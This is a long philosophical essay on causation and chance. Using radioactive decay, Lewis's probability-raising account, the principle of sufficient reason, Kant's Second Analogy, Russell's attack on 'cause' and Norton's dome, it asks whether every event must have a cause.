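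She suspects that ordinary language keeps the belief alive, because "make it happen" can mean either producing an event or making sure that it occurs. In an example of J. L. Austin's, a golfer with no skill sinks a difficult putt. The golfer produced the motion that took the ball into the hole, but could not have made sure that it would go in.

The appeal to a whole cause is weakest for Feynman's bomb. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, even the complete earlier state of the world gives only a probability that the counter will reach its reading. A defender of necessity must then either rely on a deterministic theory such as Bohm's or deny that the person who set up the bomb caused the explosion. Lewis (1986) argues against this denial in *Postscripts to "Causation"*. Many people believe that most events had some chance of not happening, yet they still make everyday causal claims.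 A theory that makes nearly all those claims false is implausible, and Lewis thought it dishonest to accept such a theory while continuing to make them.

Even in a deterministic world, an event could guarantee an effect without causing it. Sosa and Tooley consider the definition that C causes E if C, together with some other actual condition and a law, logically implies E, but not if either C or the law is left out. Suppose that striking a match in dry air causes it to light, and that a dog happens to bark in another country. The statement "either the dog did not bark or somebody struck the match" is true because somebody struck the match. If this statement and the dry air serve as the other condition, then together with the barking and the law they imply that the match lights. The barking therefore meets the definition, though it has nothing to do with the match.

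### Raising the probability

In the 1970s Patrick Suppes and Nancy Cartwright developed theories on which causes make their effects more probable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* gives smoking as an example, since it causes lung cancer although not all smokers develop the disease. In its simplest form, the idea is that C is a cause of E if

*P*(E | C) > *P*(E | not-C)

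where *P*(E | C) is the probability of E given C.

Raising an event's probability is not enough to cause it. Glynn (2011) points out in *A Probabilistic Analysis of Causation* that two effects of a common cause can raise each other's probability. Suppose that a technician tosses a coin to decide whether to put a source between two detectors. If the source is there, each detector has an 80% chance of clicking, independently of the other. If it is not, neither can click. The right detector then has an 80% chance of clicking if the left one clicks, but only about a 13% chance if the left one doesn't, even though neither click causes the other. Holding other factors fixed solves this problem. When the source is present, the right detector clicks 80% of the time whether or not the left one does.

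Lewis pointed out two difficulties with this remedy. First, we must specify which factors to hold fixed, and the natural answer, "the other causes of E", explains causation in terms of causes. (He noted that Cartwright did not offer her theory as a definition, so this circularity need not be a problem for her.) Second, if C was certain to occur, the probability of not-C is zero, and *P*(E | not-C) is undefined because calculating it means dividing by zero. The theory would therefore not apply to any cause in a deterministic world.

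On Lewis's own account, C is a cause of E if both occur and E's chance just after C was much higher than it would have been without C. "Much higher" means higher by a large factor, so a cause may raise the chance of its effect from 0.1% to only 1%. Lewis also counts C as a cause of E if a chain of such steps leads from C to E.

He imagined somebody who connects a bomb to a randomizer that counts clicks near a radioactive source. If the bomb explodes, that person caused the explosion, however low the chance was set. If nothing could cause an event whose chance was below, say, 0.2%, then a bomber who set the chance lower than that could not cause an explosion, even though the bomb might still go off.

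### Two sources and one click

Imagine a detector beside two radioactive sources, each containing a single unstable nucleus. In the next hour the nucleus in the strong source has a chance of 0.5 of decaying, and the one in the weak source has a chance of 0.01. They do not affect each other, and the detector registers each decay with a click and nothing else. The chance of at least one click is

1 − (0.5 × 0.99) = 0.505

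Without the strong source it would have been 0.01, and without the weak source 0.5.

At the end of the hour, the detector has registered one click. The chance that only the strong source would produce one was 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495, and the chance that only the weak source would was 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.005. So an observer who knows nothing else should be 99% confident that the strong source caused it. But a chemist then finds that the strong source's nucleus is intact and the weak source's nucleus has turned into another element, so the weak source caused the click.

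The strong source made a click about 50 times more probable, so it passes both the simple test and Lewis's, but it did not cause this click. So raising the probability of an event that then happens is not enough to cause it.

The weak source raised the chance only from 0.5 to 0.505, which is too little for Lewis's direct test. It still counts as a cause through his chains, because a click at that exact moment would have been extremely improbable without the particle already on its way from the weak source, and there would have been no such particle without the source. But the chains cannot rule out the strong source as a cause, since on Lewis's account a large enough rise in chance is sufficient by itself.

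Lewis discussed a similar objection. If E had an 88% chance with C and would have had a 3% chance without it, a critic may say that C is only probably a cause, because E might have happened anyway. Lewis replied that the critic assumes a hidden fact about whether E would have happened without C, and that no such fact exists if E is truly a matter of chance. His reply does not help here, because the chemist found an ordinary fact about which nucleus had changed.

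Jonathan Schaffer describes a fairy-tale case with the same structure. Merlin casts a spell that may turn the king and the prince into frogs, and Morgana casts one that may turn the prince and the queen into frogs. The king and the prince become frogs, but the queen does not. Morgana's spell made the prince's transformation more probable, but Merlin's caused it. Schaffer also sketches a physics case involving an atom of uranium-238.

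A defender of Lewis could describe the effect more precisely, as a click from a particle with an energy that the strong source cannot produce. This works only if the two sources emit different particles. If they emit the same kind, nothing about the click itself shows which source caused it, and only the path from one nucleus to the detector determines that. So Lewis's account seems to need something like Anscombe's idea that effects come from their causes.

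A cause can even lower the probability of its effect. Suppose only the strong source is in place, and a technician replaces it with the weak one. The chance of a click falls from 0.5 to 0.01. If the detector clicks anyway, the replacement helped to cause the click, because the particle came from a nucleus that the technician put there. Lewis gave a similar example, in which somebody throws a switch that turns off a reliable system and turns on an unreliable one, and the unreliable one happens to work. He could count throwing the switch as a cause because each step in the chain raises the chance of the next, even though throwing the switch does not raise the chance of the final effect.

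Steward distinguishes between the factors that matter to whether something happens and the process that produces it. Probabilistic theories are mainly about the factors, which makes them useful for deciding whether a fertiliser increases crop yields. Anscombe was interested in the process. The strong source made a click likely, but the weak source produced the one that occurred. Weinberger writes in *The Red Herring of Probability Raising* that more recent theories represent causes in diagrams that do not specify whether a cause raises or lowers the probability of its effect. Researchers work that out from the probabilities and further causal assumptions.

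### Does a single decay have a cause?

Del Santo describes a scientist, Clara, who carries a canister of radioactive material into a sealed room where her colleague Eric is sitting. Eric later develops radiation poisoning. Anyone who holds Clara responsible accepts that a cause need not guarantee its effect. But Eric's poisoning differs from radioactive decay itself, because the radiation reached him from outside, while nothing is known to strike a nucleus and make it decay.

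Some philosophers would say that the decay still has causes, though no sufficient cause. A lead-212 nucleus that had never formed could not have decayed, so its formation raised the chance of the decay from zero. That satisfies Lewis's test in its simplest form. The structure of the nucleus also contributes, because it helps determine the decay constant. Anscombe took this view, saying that the emission occurs because the radioactive material is there, but that this causation is "mere hap".

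Lewis added that a chance event may have causes, but that nothing causes it to happen rather than not. Likewise, the formation of a nucleus may be a cause of its decay at 3:07, but it does not cause the nucleus to decay then rather than at 3:08.

One could also say that the decay has no cause. On this view, to cause an event is to set it off, and nothing set off the decay, since the nucleus had the same structure for all the hours it survived. The nucleus may also have formed too long ago for its formation to seem like a cause. The thorium-232 in the Earth's rocks formed before the Earth did, and few people would say that an event billions of years ago caused a click this afternoon. Lewis would not have objected to so remote a cause. He accepted that the Big Bang did not kill anyone but is still a cause of every death, as it is of every other later event.

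In *Causation in Quantum Mechanics*, Healey (2010) finds a similar division between physicists and philosophers. Physicists have often concluded that a principle of causality fails whenever a uranium nucleus decays. Most philosophers since Hans Reichenbach have accepted that nothing beforehand made the decay inevitable, and have looked for accounts of causation that work with or without determinism.

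No experiment could settle whether to call the formation of a nucleus a cause of its decay. People who disagree about this can agree on when the nucleus formed, what its structure is, how probable its decay was in any hour and whether anything changed just before it. They differ over what a cause has to do, and the same choice affects what they should say about the bomb. If no hidden variable fixes the decays, the answers are:

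| What a cause must do | Does a single decay have a cause? | Did the person who set up the bomb cause the explosion? |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee the effect | No | No |
| Set the effect off by a change just beforehand | No | No, but the counter's reading did |
| Make the effect much more probable | Yes, the formation of the nucleus | Yes |
| Be what the effect comes from | Yes, the unstable nucleus | Yes |

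The disagreement over whether a hidden variable exists, however, is about the world. If Bohm's theory is true, the first answer about a single decay would be "yes", at least for alpha decay.

Decays are therefore uncaused only if causes must guarantee their effects or set them off. Even then, they would undermine reason only if people had to find causes of that kind to reason about the world. But a doctor can have good grounds for tracing an infection to a single contact without knowing of anything that guaranteed the illness.

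## Arguments that reason requires every event to have a cause

Two arguments conclude that people could not know or reason about the world unless every event had a cause or a reason. One appeals to the principle of sufficient reason, the claim that every fact, or every contingent fact (one that could have been otherwise), has an explanation. The other is Immanuel Kant's argument that without causes nobody could tell a change in the world from a change in what they are looking at.

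### Leibniz's principle

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz named the principle of sufficient reason. In the *Monadology* he wrote that no fact is real without a sufficient reason "why it is thus and not otherwise", although people usually cannot know the reason. He thought that all reasoning rests on this principle and on the principle that contradictions are false. The principle of sufficient reason differs from determinism. Hoefer notes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that God could satisfy Leibniz's principle by willing each thing to be as it is, even if the laws of nature did not determine how things would be.

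The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Principle of Sufficient Reason* describes three arguments that Leibniz gave for the principle. One concerns a thing's "requisites", the conditions without which it could not exist. Leibniz argued that if a thing exists, all its requisites are in place, and that if they are all in place, the thing exists, so together they are a sufficient reason for it. Opponents of the principle deny the second claim. On the usual interpretation of quantum mechanics, a lead-212 nucleus can meet every condition for decaying and still not decay until an hour later. In *A New Defense of the Principle of Sufficient Reason*, Della Rocca (2023) defends an argument of Leibniz's that most philosophers think begs the question, and supports the disputed premise in a way Leibniz did not foresee.

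Leibniz also argued from his theory of truth, which holds that "Caesar crossed the Rubicon" is true because the complete concept of Caesar contains crossing the Rubicon. He believed the principle before he developed this theory, so he may have adopted it because it fitted the principle. His remaining argument was inductive: people know the reasons for many facts and know of no fact that lacks one. New evidence can weaken such an argument, and physicists now know of a large class of events whose timing their best theory does not explain, though nobody has shown that no explanation exists.

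Other eighteenth-century philosophers were divided. David Hume pointed out that people can conceive of a thing's beginning without conceiving of a cause, and that no contradiction results. Christian Wolff tried to derive a contradiction by arguing that a thing that existed without a reason would exist because of nothing, which is absurd. Kant replied that Wolff was using "nothing" in two senses, since having no reason is different from having a reason called "nothing". The mathematician Leonhard Euler complained that some people used the principle to infer that a thing was impossible when they merely did not know its cause.

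### The argument from knowledge

In *Ex Nihilo Nihil Fit*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss (2002) defends the principle that every event has a cause by arguing that denying it has disastrous consequences. He borrows an example from Nicholas Rescher. If investigators announced that a plane crash had no cause, people would assume the investigators had not found it. A critic could say that people would assume this only because uncaused crashes are so unlikely. Pruss answers that if crashes could happen for no reason at all, nobody would be entitled to call them unlikely.

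Koons and Pruss (2020), in *Skepticism and the principle of sufficient reason*, develop this answer into an argument about all knowledge of the world:

1. If people cannot know the principle of sufficient reason, then for all they know, some natural events could happen for no reason.
2. If some could, any could, including a person's perceptions.
3. An event that happens for no reason has no probability.
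4. So people could not say that their perceptions are unlikely to have arisen from nothing.
5. If they could not say this, they could not know that their perceptions give them knowledge of the world.
6. But they do know this, so they can know the principle.

Premise 5 relies on the idea that knowledge requires the right kind of connection with its object. If the light entering someone's eyes had popped into existence in front of a computer screen, that person would not be seeing the screen, even if the light happened to match it. Premise 2 rules out convenient exceptions. Graham Oppy, for example, has suggested that only events with nothing before them might lack causes. Koons and Pruss reply that people cannot simply assume that anything came before their present experience. Even their memories of a past might have arisen from nothing.

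The case for premise 3 begins with what a chance is. It may be the tendency of some set-up to produce a result, or the frequency with which the result would follow given earlier conditions of a certain kind. An event that happens for no reason has no set-up with a tendency to produce it, and no earlier conditions that bear on it. Koons and Pruss consider ten coins that appear from nowhere. There are 1,024 possible arrangements and no reason to favour any of them, but this makes the probability of ten heads 1/1024 only if the arrangements have probabilities in the first place. The arrangements would still be all alike if none of them had a probability.

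Giving each uncaused event a tiny chance does not help. Pruss (2011) imagines an infinite series of possible bricks, weighing 2.5 kilograms, 2.25, 2.125 and so on, any of which might appear in front of him now. Nothing favours one brick over another, but if each had the same chance above zero, however small, the expected number of bricks would be infinite.

### Quantum events and premise 3

Radioactive decay seems to be a counterexample to premise 3. A lead-212 nucleus has about a 0.0018% chance of decaying in the next second, whether or not anything makes it decay. So either an event can happen for no reason and still have a probability, or radioactive decay happens for a reason.

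Koons and Pruss take the second view. They hold that if events of some kind have a stable frequency, and would still have it in slightly different circumstances, something must explain the frequency. The events then have what they call "a probabilistic or stochastic explanation". On this view, the decay constant and the nuclear structure behind it are enough to satisfy the principle. The argument therefore applies to lawless events, since undetermined events with definite chances do not threaten knowledge in the way it describes.

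A formula that Koons and Pruss use shows why. Let *e* be the probability that a certain kind of event occurs through its normal causes, and *d* the probability that it occurs without them. If both are small, the share of such events that lack normal causes is about

*d*/(*e* + *d*)

Suppose a detector has a probability *e* of 0.2 of clicking in the next minute because of a decay in the sample, and a probability *d* of 0.002 of clicking because of a chance disturbance in its electronics. About 1% of its clicks are false. A physicist can allow for that because *d* has a value, which the physicist can measure with the sample removed. If *d* had no value, nobody could say what share of the clicks was false. Koons and Pruss add that any particular kind of perception is rare, so *e* is small, and *d* would have to be far smaller than *e* for people to trust their senses.

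They also claim that quantum mechanics depends on the principle, because the evidence for the theory is statistical. The 2,602 charge jumps the Yale team recorded are evidence for a law of decay only if the team can dismiss the rival idea that the whole sequence happened for no reason. Scientists use statistics to compare hypotheses by how probable the data would be under each one. Under this rival the data have no probability, so no number of jumps can count against it. In their view, people must therefore rule it out before weighing the evidence.

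The argument has weak points even against lawless events. Step 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone, because a person can have a low credence in something that has no objective chance. Koons and Pruss answer with a theorem of the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti, which shows that if someone thinks the order of a series of results does not affect its probability, their credences behave as though the results had a fixed but unknown chance. Koons and Pruss conclude that having credences commits people to objective chances. De Finetti concluded instead that people can do without objective chances, so the theorem alone does not settle whether credences require them.

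Another difficulty is that the principle rules out uncaused perceptions but not perceptions with deceptive causes. René Descartes imagined a demon who produces all of someone's experiences. The demon would explain these experiences, but the victim would still know nothing about the world. Koons and Pruss claim only to remove one sceptical threat. But people need some other reason to dismiss the demon, and that reason might also entitle them to dismiss uncaused perceptions.

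Koons and Pruss concede that their argument fails if laws of nature are only patterns in what happens, as David Lewis believed. The possibilities that matter to knowledge could then be those in which the actual patterns continue and perceptions therefore have their usual causes. Koons and Pruss reject this view of laws, so their argument depends on their case against it.

Pruss (2013), in *A Cosmological Argument*, also argues that some scientific conclusions depend on assuming that things have explanations. He imagines someone who learns what pets many colleagues have and finds that they are all dogs. This supports the claim that every colleague with a pet has a dog, but not that every colleague has a dog. Similarly, Pruss says, the success of evolutionary theory supports only the claim that every organism that has an explanation has an evolutionary one. To conclude that every organism evolved,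 biologists must also assume that every organism has an explanation. *Reasoning Without the Principle of Sufficient Reason* denies that choosing between theories depends on any such principle. Without assuming that every fact has an explanation, a biologist can treat "this beetle has no explanation" as a rival hypothesis and reject it because it would make the beetle's detailed resemblance to other beetles a coincidence.

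### Whether the principle makes every truth necessary

The philosopher Peter van Inwagen argued in 1983 that the principle of sufficient reason leads to an absurdity. Pruss (2009) sets out the argument in detail in *Modal Fatalism*. All contingent truths joined together form one large truth, which is itself contingent, so by the principle something explains it. If the explanation is contingent, it is one of the truths in the collection, so it would have to explain itself, which no contingent truth can do. If the explanation is necessary, it cannot explain why something contingent is true, since it would have held even if the contingent thing had been false. Van Inwagen concludes that "if the Principle is true, every truth is a necessary truth" (quoted by a questioner in Reasonable Faith's *Leibniz's Cosmological Argument and the PSR*).

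Baruch Spinoza accepted something like this conclusion and held that only one world is possible. Pruss instead rejects the assumption that an explanation must necessitate what it explains. Astronomers explain the planets' elliptical orbits by gravity and the planets' earlier positions and speeds, even though these do not rule out another force that would have pushed the planets off course. Similarly, a dog's silence has a good explanation if none of the causes of barking occurred. But anyone who thinks things can happen for no reason must admit that the dog might have barked anyway, so for them even this explanation does not guarantee the silence.

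Pruss also uses a quantum example, in which an electron has amplitudes of 0.6 for spin up and 0.8 for spin down, and a measurement gives "up". Pruss explains this result by the "up" part of the electron's quantum state, which gave "up" a probability of 0.36. If the result had been "down", the "down" part would have explained it. Pruss reads "sufficient reason" as a reason sufficient to explain a fact, rather than one sufficient to guarantee it.

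This reply to the objection assumes that something necessary can explain all contingent truths together. Pruss proposes a God who exists necessarily and chose freely among possible worlds, and admits that the objection may have no solution without such a choice. Someone who does not believe in this God can still accept that an explanation of a single event need not guarantee that the event happens.

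The reply also weakens the principle. Leibniz demanded a reason why things are "thus and not otherwise", but Pruss does not require an explanation to show why one result occurred rather than another, so he can accept a world in which nothing determines when a nucleus decays.

### How to explain a chance event

Philosophers of science have also disagreed about whether a probability can explain anything. Carl Hempel held in the 1960s that explaining an event by a statistical law means showing that people had good reason to expect it, so the law must make the event highly probable. Mellor argued in 1976 that an event with a probability below one half is not well explained. On either view, physicists cannot explain why a particular uranium nucleus decayed in a particular minute.

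In *A Deductive-Nomological Model of Probabilistic Explanation*, Railton (1978) rejects Hempel's demand for high probability. Suppose a wheel of fortune has 99 red stops and one black stop, and it halts at random. On Hempel's view, people can explain why it halted on red but not why it halted on black, though the same process produces both results. They also cannot explain why it halted at any particular red stop, since each has a probability of only 1%.

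Railton thinks that explaining an event means describing the mechanism that produced it. Prediction is not enough, because a falling barometer predicts bad weather without explaining it. His main example is the alpha decay of a uranium-238 nucleus. The explanation starts with the theory of tunnelling, from which physicists derive the law that every undisturbed uranium-238 nucleus has the same probability of decaying in a given length of time. The nucleus in the example was undisturbed, so it had that probability, which is about 3 in 10¹⁶ for one minute. Railton then adds a "parenthetic addendum" stating that the nucleus did decay.

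According to Railton, this explains "why the decay improbably took place, which is how it did". It does not explain why the decay had to happen, because it didn't have to. Asking for more means asking for what Railton calls "chances without chance", a sufficient reason why one possibility came about rather than another.

Railton says such an explanation is true only if alpha decay really is a matter of chance. If Bohm's theory is right, the explanation is false, whatever physicists believe. Hempel, by contrast, judges a statistical explanation by what people know at the time. Railton also imagines that uranium-238 nuclei come in two hidden types, and that only one type can emit the roughly 23% of alpha particles that have slightly less energy than the rest. The law that all the nuclei have the same chance of decaying would then be false, even though it gave the right totals for large samples.

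A critic can object that the addendum only repeats the fact that needed explaining. The rest of Railton's account explains why the nucleus had a certain chance of decaying, and the addendum just reports that it decayed. Railton would reply that there is nothing more to know about a chance event, and that the addendum is still informative because it shows which process the decay came from. It also lets the explanation extend to later events, such as a mark that the alpha particle leaves on a photographic plate.

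Neither side can explain why the nucleus decayed at 3:07 rather than 3:08, unless a hidden variable fixed the time. Railton's account would have been the same for a decay at 3:08, apart from the addendum. Pruss's treatment of the electron does not help much either. One could cite the part of the quantum state that corresponds to a decay at 3:07, but the state also had a part for 3:08, with practically the same probability. Some other differences can be explained, such as why a polonium-212 nucleus decayed this morning and a thorium-232 nucleus did not.

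Leibniz demanded a reason why things are one way and not another. If there is no hidden variable, no such reason exists for the moment at which an atom decays. The argument from knowledge does not show that people need one, because it requires only that events have probabilities and that something accounts for those probabilities.

### Lawful without a cause, or caused by its nature

The physicist Romero (2014), in *Sufficient reason and reason enough*, keeps a principle of sufficient reason but gives up the claim that every event has a cause. In his view, causation is only one way events come about. Decays obey the probabilistic laws of quantum mechanics, but no earlier event causes them. He therefore restates the principle as "Every fact results lawfully from previous facts". He considers this a rule of research justified by its success, not a necessary truth or a law of nature. In 1930,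 when energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, Wolfgang Pauli proposed an unseen particle, the neutrino, instead of accepting the loss without explanation. Experiments still had to show that the neutrino exists.

Feser argues in *Causality and Radioactive Decay* that radioactive decays have causes. He works in the tradition of the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas, who thought that a thing can behave in certain ways simply because of its nature, with nothing pushing it at the time, as when a heavy object falls. Feser suggests that a radioactive atom similarly has, by its nature, a certain probability of decaying in the next minute, so the decay has a "formal cause" in that nature. The decay would also have an "efficient cause" in whatever produced the atom, however long ago. Feser compares this with the steady motion of a body through empty space, which some philosophers attribute to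 the body's own inertia.

Romero says that no earlier event is necessary for the decay. But the nucleus must have formed before it could decay, and Romero defines a cause as an event without which the process leading to the effect can never occur. He therefore seems to need a stricter definition to exclude the formation of the nucleus. Neither of Feser's causes, however, accounts for when the decay happens.

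Feser also argues that anyone who thinks quantum mechanics refutes causality bears the burden of proof, since physics may leave out some of what causation involves. He is right that the theory's equations do not specify which conditions count as causes. But his stronger claim, that nobody can coherently deny the principle of causality, needs as much support as his opponents' claim does.

### The house and the ship

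According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, revised 1787) accepts a version of the principle of sufficient reason as a condition of possible experience, but confines it to things that appear in space and time. His argument, in the Second Analogy, begins with two examples.

Someone looking at a large house sees the roof, then the windows, then the door. The perceptions come one after another, but the parts of the house exist together, and the person could have started with the door. Someone watching a ship drift down a river sees it first upstream and then downstream. These perceptions also come one after another, but here the ship itself has moved, and the person could not have seen the two positions in the opposite order. On one reading, Kant's argument runs as follows:

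1. Perceptions come one after another, whether or not the things perceived do.
2. Nobody perceives time itself, so nobody can check a perceived thing against time to see when it existed.
3. So the order of perceptions alone cannot show whether a person is watching a change or looking over something that stays the same.
4. People can recognise a change only by treating the order of its stages as fixed by a rule.
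5. A rule that fixes the order makes the later stage follow necessarily from something earlier, which is to say that the change has a cause.
6. So every change that people can experience has a cause.

Kant's claim goes further than saying that causes are useful. If he is right, a physicist who records a decay as an event has already assumed that it has a cause, and no experiment could show that it has none.

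### Strawson's objection

The British philosopher P. F. Strawson accepted much of Kant's starting point but thought it did not support his conclusion. In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966) he called the crucial step "a non sequitur of numbing grossness". He objected that Kant used "necessary" in two ways. If a ship moves from upstream to downstream, and light from each position reaches the observer without unusual delay, then the observer must see the upstream position first. The order of the perceptions is necessary given that the ship moved, but it does not follow that the ship had to move. If it had drifted downstream by pure chance, the observer would have seen the same things in the same order.

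The charge on a levitated glass sphere is a clearer case. The instruments show one value before a decay and another after it. Given that the charge changed in that order and the instruments were working, the physicists could not have recorded the values in reverse, whether or not anything fixed the time of the decay.

Some defenders of Kant read the argument as one about evidence. They say people need rules to justify the belief that one state came before another, not to have perceptions in a certain order. Someone who sees two undated pictures of a ship cannot tell which came first without knowing about currents, wind and steering. This is a better argument, but the rules it requires need not be deterministic. Suppose one undated record of an isolated nucleus shows lead-212 and another shows the same nucleus as bismuth-212. The lead came first, because lead-212 turns into bismuth-212, which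 does not turn back unless something from outside acts on it. This rule determines the order of the two states but not when the change takes place.

Strawson kept a weaker conclusion, that people could experience a world of objects, as distinct from a stream of impressions, only if those objects were fairly stable and changed in fairly regular ways. To recognise a ship as the one they saw a minute ago, they must be able to rely on ships not turning into trees or jumping at random from one river to another. But the argument does not rule out exceptions or establish exactly how much regularity is enough. The Yale team could recognise and date undetermined events only because it had a steady laser, reliable electronics and spheres that did not change their charge for no reason.

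### Grete Hermann and causes found afterwards

Grete Hermann, a follower of Kant who had studied mathematics with Emmy Noether, went to Leipzig in the early 1930s to discuss the quantum challenge to Kant with Heisenberg and his student Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker. One of their examples, Heisenberg recalls in his memoir *Physics and Beyond*, was a single atom of radium B, now known as lead-214, which has a half-life of about 27 minutes. Hermann said that if physicists had not found a cause for the moment of its decay, they should keep looking. Heisenberg replied that they had already found everything that mattered. He argued that the emitted electron also behaves as a wave, and that a further cause fixing its direction would conflict with the interference such waves show. His argument was too strong, because in Bohm's later theory particles have definite paths and interference still occurs.

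In a 1935 essay, Hermann defended causality in another way. She accepted that physicists would not find further properties that let them predict each result, but argued that causality requires only that every event have causes, not that anyone can predict it, and that physicists might be able to identify the causes afterward.

Grete Hermann used a version of Heisenberg's microscope. A photon bounces off an electron whose position is uncertain, passes through a lens and leaves a mark on a photographic plate. Nobody could have predicted where the mark would be, but once it is there, a physicist can work back to where the electron was when the photon hit it, and can then explain step by step how the collision and the lens sent the photon to that spot. This explanation holds only relative to this observation. If the plate had been at a different distance from the lens, the mark would have revealed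 the electron's momentum instead, and the physicist would have given a different causal explanation.

Hermann was right that causality and predictability are different. But the causes she identifies are not sufficient causes that existed before the event. The electron's position explains where the mark appeared, and the physicist infers that position from the mark. Before the collision, the quantum state gave only probabilities for where the electron would be found, and her account does not explain why it was there and not elsewhere.

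Hermann's causes may still be enough to solve Kant's original problem. To know that a decay came before a detector's click, a physicist needs to know that particles travel from nuclei to detectors and set them off. A cause found afterwards can establish that order, even if nobody could have predicted the click.

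## Laws of nature with and without causes

Physicists derive a nucleus's chance of decaying from laws of nature, so the meaning of that chance depends on what a law is. If laws are only patterns in what happens, people can reason about decays from those patterns, and nothing has to produce the patterns or any single decay. If laws are more than patterns, causes may be part of what they are.

### Constant conjunction

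David Hume gave the classic version of the pattern view in his *Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). When one billiard ball strikes another, an observer sees one motion and then another, but never a tie between them. Hume wrote that events seem "conjoined, but never connected". After many similar collisions, the observer comes to expect the second motion on seeing the first, and mistakes this habit of mind for a bond between the balls. Hume therefore defined a cause as an object followed by another, where every object like the first is followed by one like the second. The physicist Anselmi quotes these passages in *On Causality and Predictivity* (2026) to argue that fundamental physics should give up causality altogether.

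Hume added that "in other words" the second object would not have existed without the first, which is a different claim from saying that the second always follows the first. A barometer may fall before every storm, but the storm would have arrived without the barometer.

On a regularity account, a law is a pattern that holds everywhere, and it does not make anything happen. Defenders of this account have to explain how laws differ from patterns that hold by accident. Probably no solid sphere of gold is more than a mile wide, and the same is true of spheres of uranium-235. Only the statement about uranium looks like a law, because a lump of uranium-235 would explode long before it reached that size.

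Hume's definition also does not allow for chance. He thought people speak of chance only because they do not know the real causes. About half of any large sample of lead-212 decays within 10.6 hours, but individual nuclei do not decay at a fixed interval after they form. A modern follower of Hume can treat that proportion as the law, but must then explain how it relates to a single nucleus.

### Russell's attack

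In *On the Notion of Cause*, Russell (1912) called the law of causality "a relic of a bygone age" and wanted philosophers to stop using the word "cause". He argued that the rule "same cause, same effect" is useless to science. Suppose putting a penny into a slot machine causes a ticket to come out. Some time must pass between the two events, and an earthquake could wreck the machine in that time. To guarantee the ticket, the cause would have to include the absence of earthquakes and the state of everything else nearby. If it leaves any of this out, the rule can have exceptions. But the more the cause includes, the less likely it is to happen again, and a cause that includes the whole environment will almost certainly happen only once, which leaves the rule no second case to apply to.

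Russell insisted on the gap in time because he thought it "too strange to be accepted" that a cause could last for a while without changing and then suddenly "explode into the effect", when it could just as well have done so earlier. Yet a lead-212 nucleus appears to behave this way, and Ernest Rutherford and Frederick Soddy had published the law of radioactive decay ten years before Russell made this argument.

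His other argument came from astronomy. To calculate how planets move, astronomers use equations of the form

d²*x*/d*t*² = *F*(*x*)/*m*

which relate a body's acceleration to the force on it at each position. Russell found nothing here to call a cause or an effect, only a formula. The formula also works equally well in both directions of time. If *x*(*t*) satisfies the equation, so does *x*(−*t*), because differentiating twice brings in a factor of −1 twice. A film of the planets run backwards therefore shows a motion that the law allows. The present positions and speeds fix the past in exactly the sense in which they fix the future, whereas people think of causes as working only forwards.

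Ross and Spurrett (2007), in *Notions of Cause*, point out that Russell also rejected Hume's idea that laws are regular sequences of events. "Unsupported bodies fall" describes such a sequence, but physicists want to know how fast they fall, which depends on their shape, the air, the latitude and the altitude. As the science improves, the sequences become less uniform, and only the equations stay the same.

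Russell still thought people could predict some things. He was willing to call striking a match the cause of its lighting, although damp matches fail, so long as nobody assumed that every event has a cause of this kind. He wrote that anyone compiling the *Nautical Almanac* for 1915 needs to assume that the law of gravitation will hold until the end of that year, but need not assume anything about 1916 until the next volume. He thought these predictions depend on the law continuing to hold, and that the evidence it will is that it has held so far.

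Anselmi extends the argument about time to quantum chance. When physicists prepare an electron with its spin up, they cannot predict the result of measuring its spin sideways. They also cannot tell from the result how the electron was prepared, so Anselmi sees no direction of time here. But the symmetry is incomplete. Once physicists know the preparation, they can use the Born rule to calculate the probability of each result. To work back from the result to the preparation, they also need to know how often the laboratory prepares each state, which they cannot learn from the laws of physics.

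Eagle (2007), in *Pragmatic Causation*, argues that Russell's arguments both depend on the assumption that causes determine their effects. Even if the whole state of the world fixes both the past and the future, a local event might guarantee a later one without the later event guaranteeing it, because the later event could also have come about in other ways. Like Anscombe, Eagle also denies that a cause must guarantee its effect, so causes can exist without a law that every event has a sufficient cause. Nancy Cartwright replied to Russell that people need causes to tell effective strategies from ineffective ones.

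Russell later changed his mind. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927) he argued that people learn about physical objects through the perceptions those objects cause, and he said that physics aims to discover the "causal skeleton of the world". For him, a causal law was a rule for inferring one event from another, and he did not return to the idea that causes compel their effects.

### Norton's dilemma

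In *Causation as Folk Science*, Norton (2003) posed a dilemma for anyone who thinks a principle of causality underlies all the sciences. If the principle rules something out, physics has so far proved it wrong. Newton thought it absurd that one body could act on another across empty space, but by the nineteenth century physicists had reluctantly accepted that gravity did so. Philosophers then reduced causation to determinism. After quantum theory undermined that view, they claimed only that causes raise the probabilities of their effects. If instead the principle can be adjusted to fit whatever physicists discover, calling a science "causal" only praises it.

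Newton's objection to action at a distance turned out to have some merit, since in Einstein's theory of gravity, changes in a gravitational field travel no faster than light. But this supports Norton's point about method, because physicists had to learn it by investigating gravity and could not have settled it beforehand.

Norton compares causes to caloric, the fluid that eighteenth-century chemists believed heat to be. Heat is not a fluid, but when it spreads along a metal bar without doing any work, its total amount stays the same and it behaves like one. In the same way, some parts of the world behave as if causes were basic, so Norton does not think that causes are fictions.

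### A mass that starts to move

Norton's frictionless dome, on which a mass at rest can start to slide in any direction without a push, is his argument against the fallback position, that even where causes do not determine events they at least give them probabilities. At a distance *r* from the top, measured along the surface, the dome has dropped by a height

*h* = 2*r*^(3/2)/(3*g*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. The pull along the surface on a unit mass is *g* times the slope d*h*/d*r*, which comes to √*r*. Newton's second law then gives

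d²*r*/d*t*² = √*r*

There is no force at the top, so a mass at rest there can stay for ever, with *r* = 0 at all times. But the equation has other solutions. For any time *T*,

*r*(*t*) = 0 up to time *T*, and (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 afterwards

Differentiating (*t* − *T*)⁴/144 twice gives (*t* − *T*)²/12, which is the square root of the original expression, as the equation requires. With distances in metres and times in seconds, the mass has moved about 7 millimetres one second after *T*, and about 56 centimetres after three seconds.

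No net force acts on the mass at *T* and its acceleration is zero, so Newton's law still holds. Norton describes *T* as the last moment of rest. The motion has no first moment at which to look for a cause, because for any moment after *T*, there is an earlier one at which the mass was already moving.

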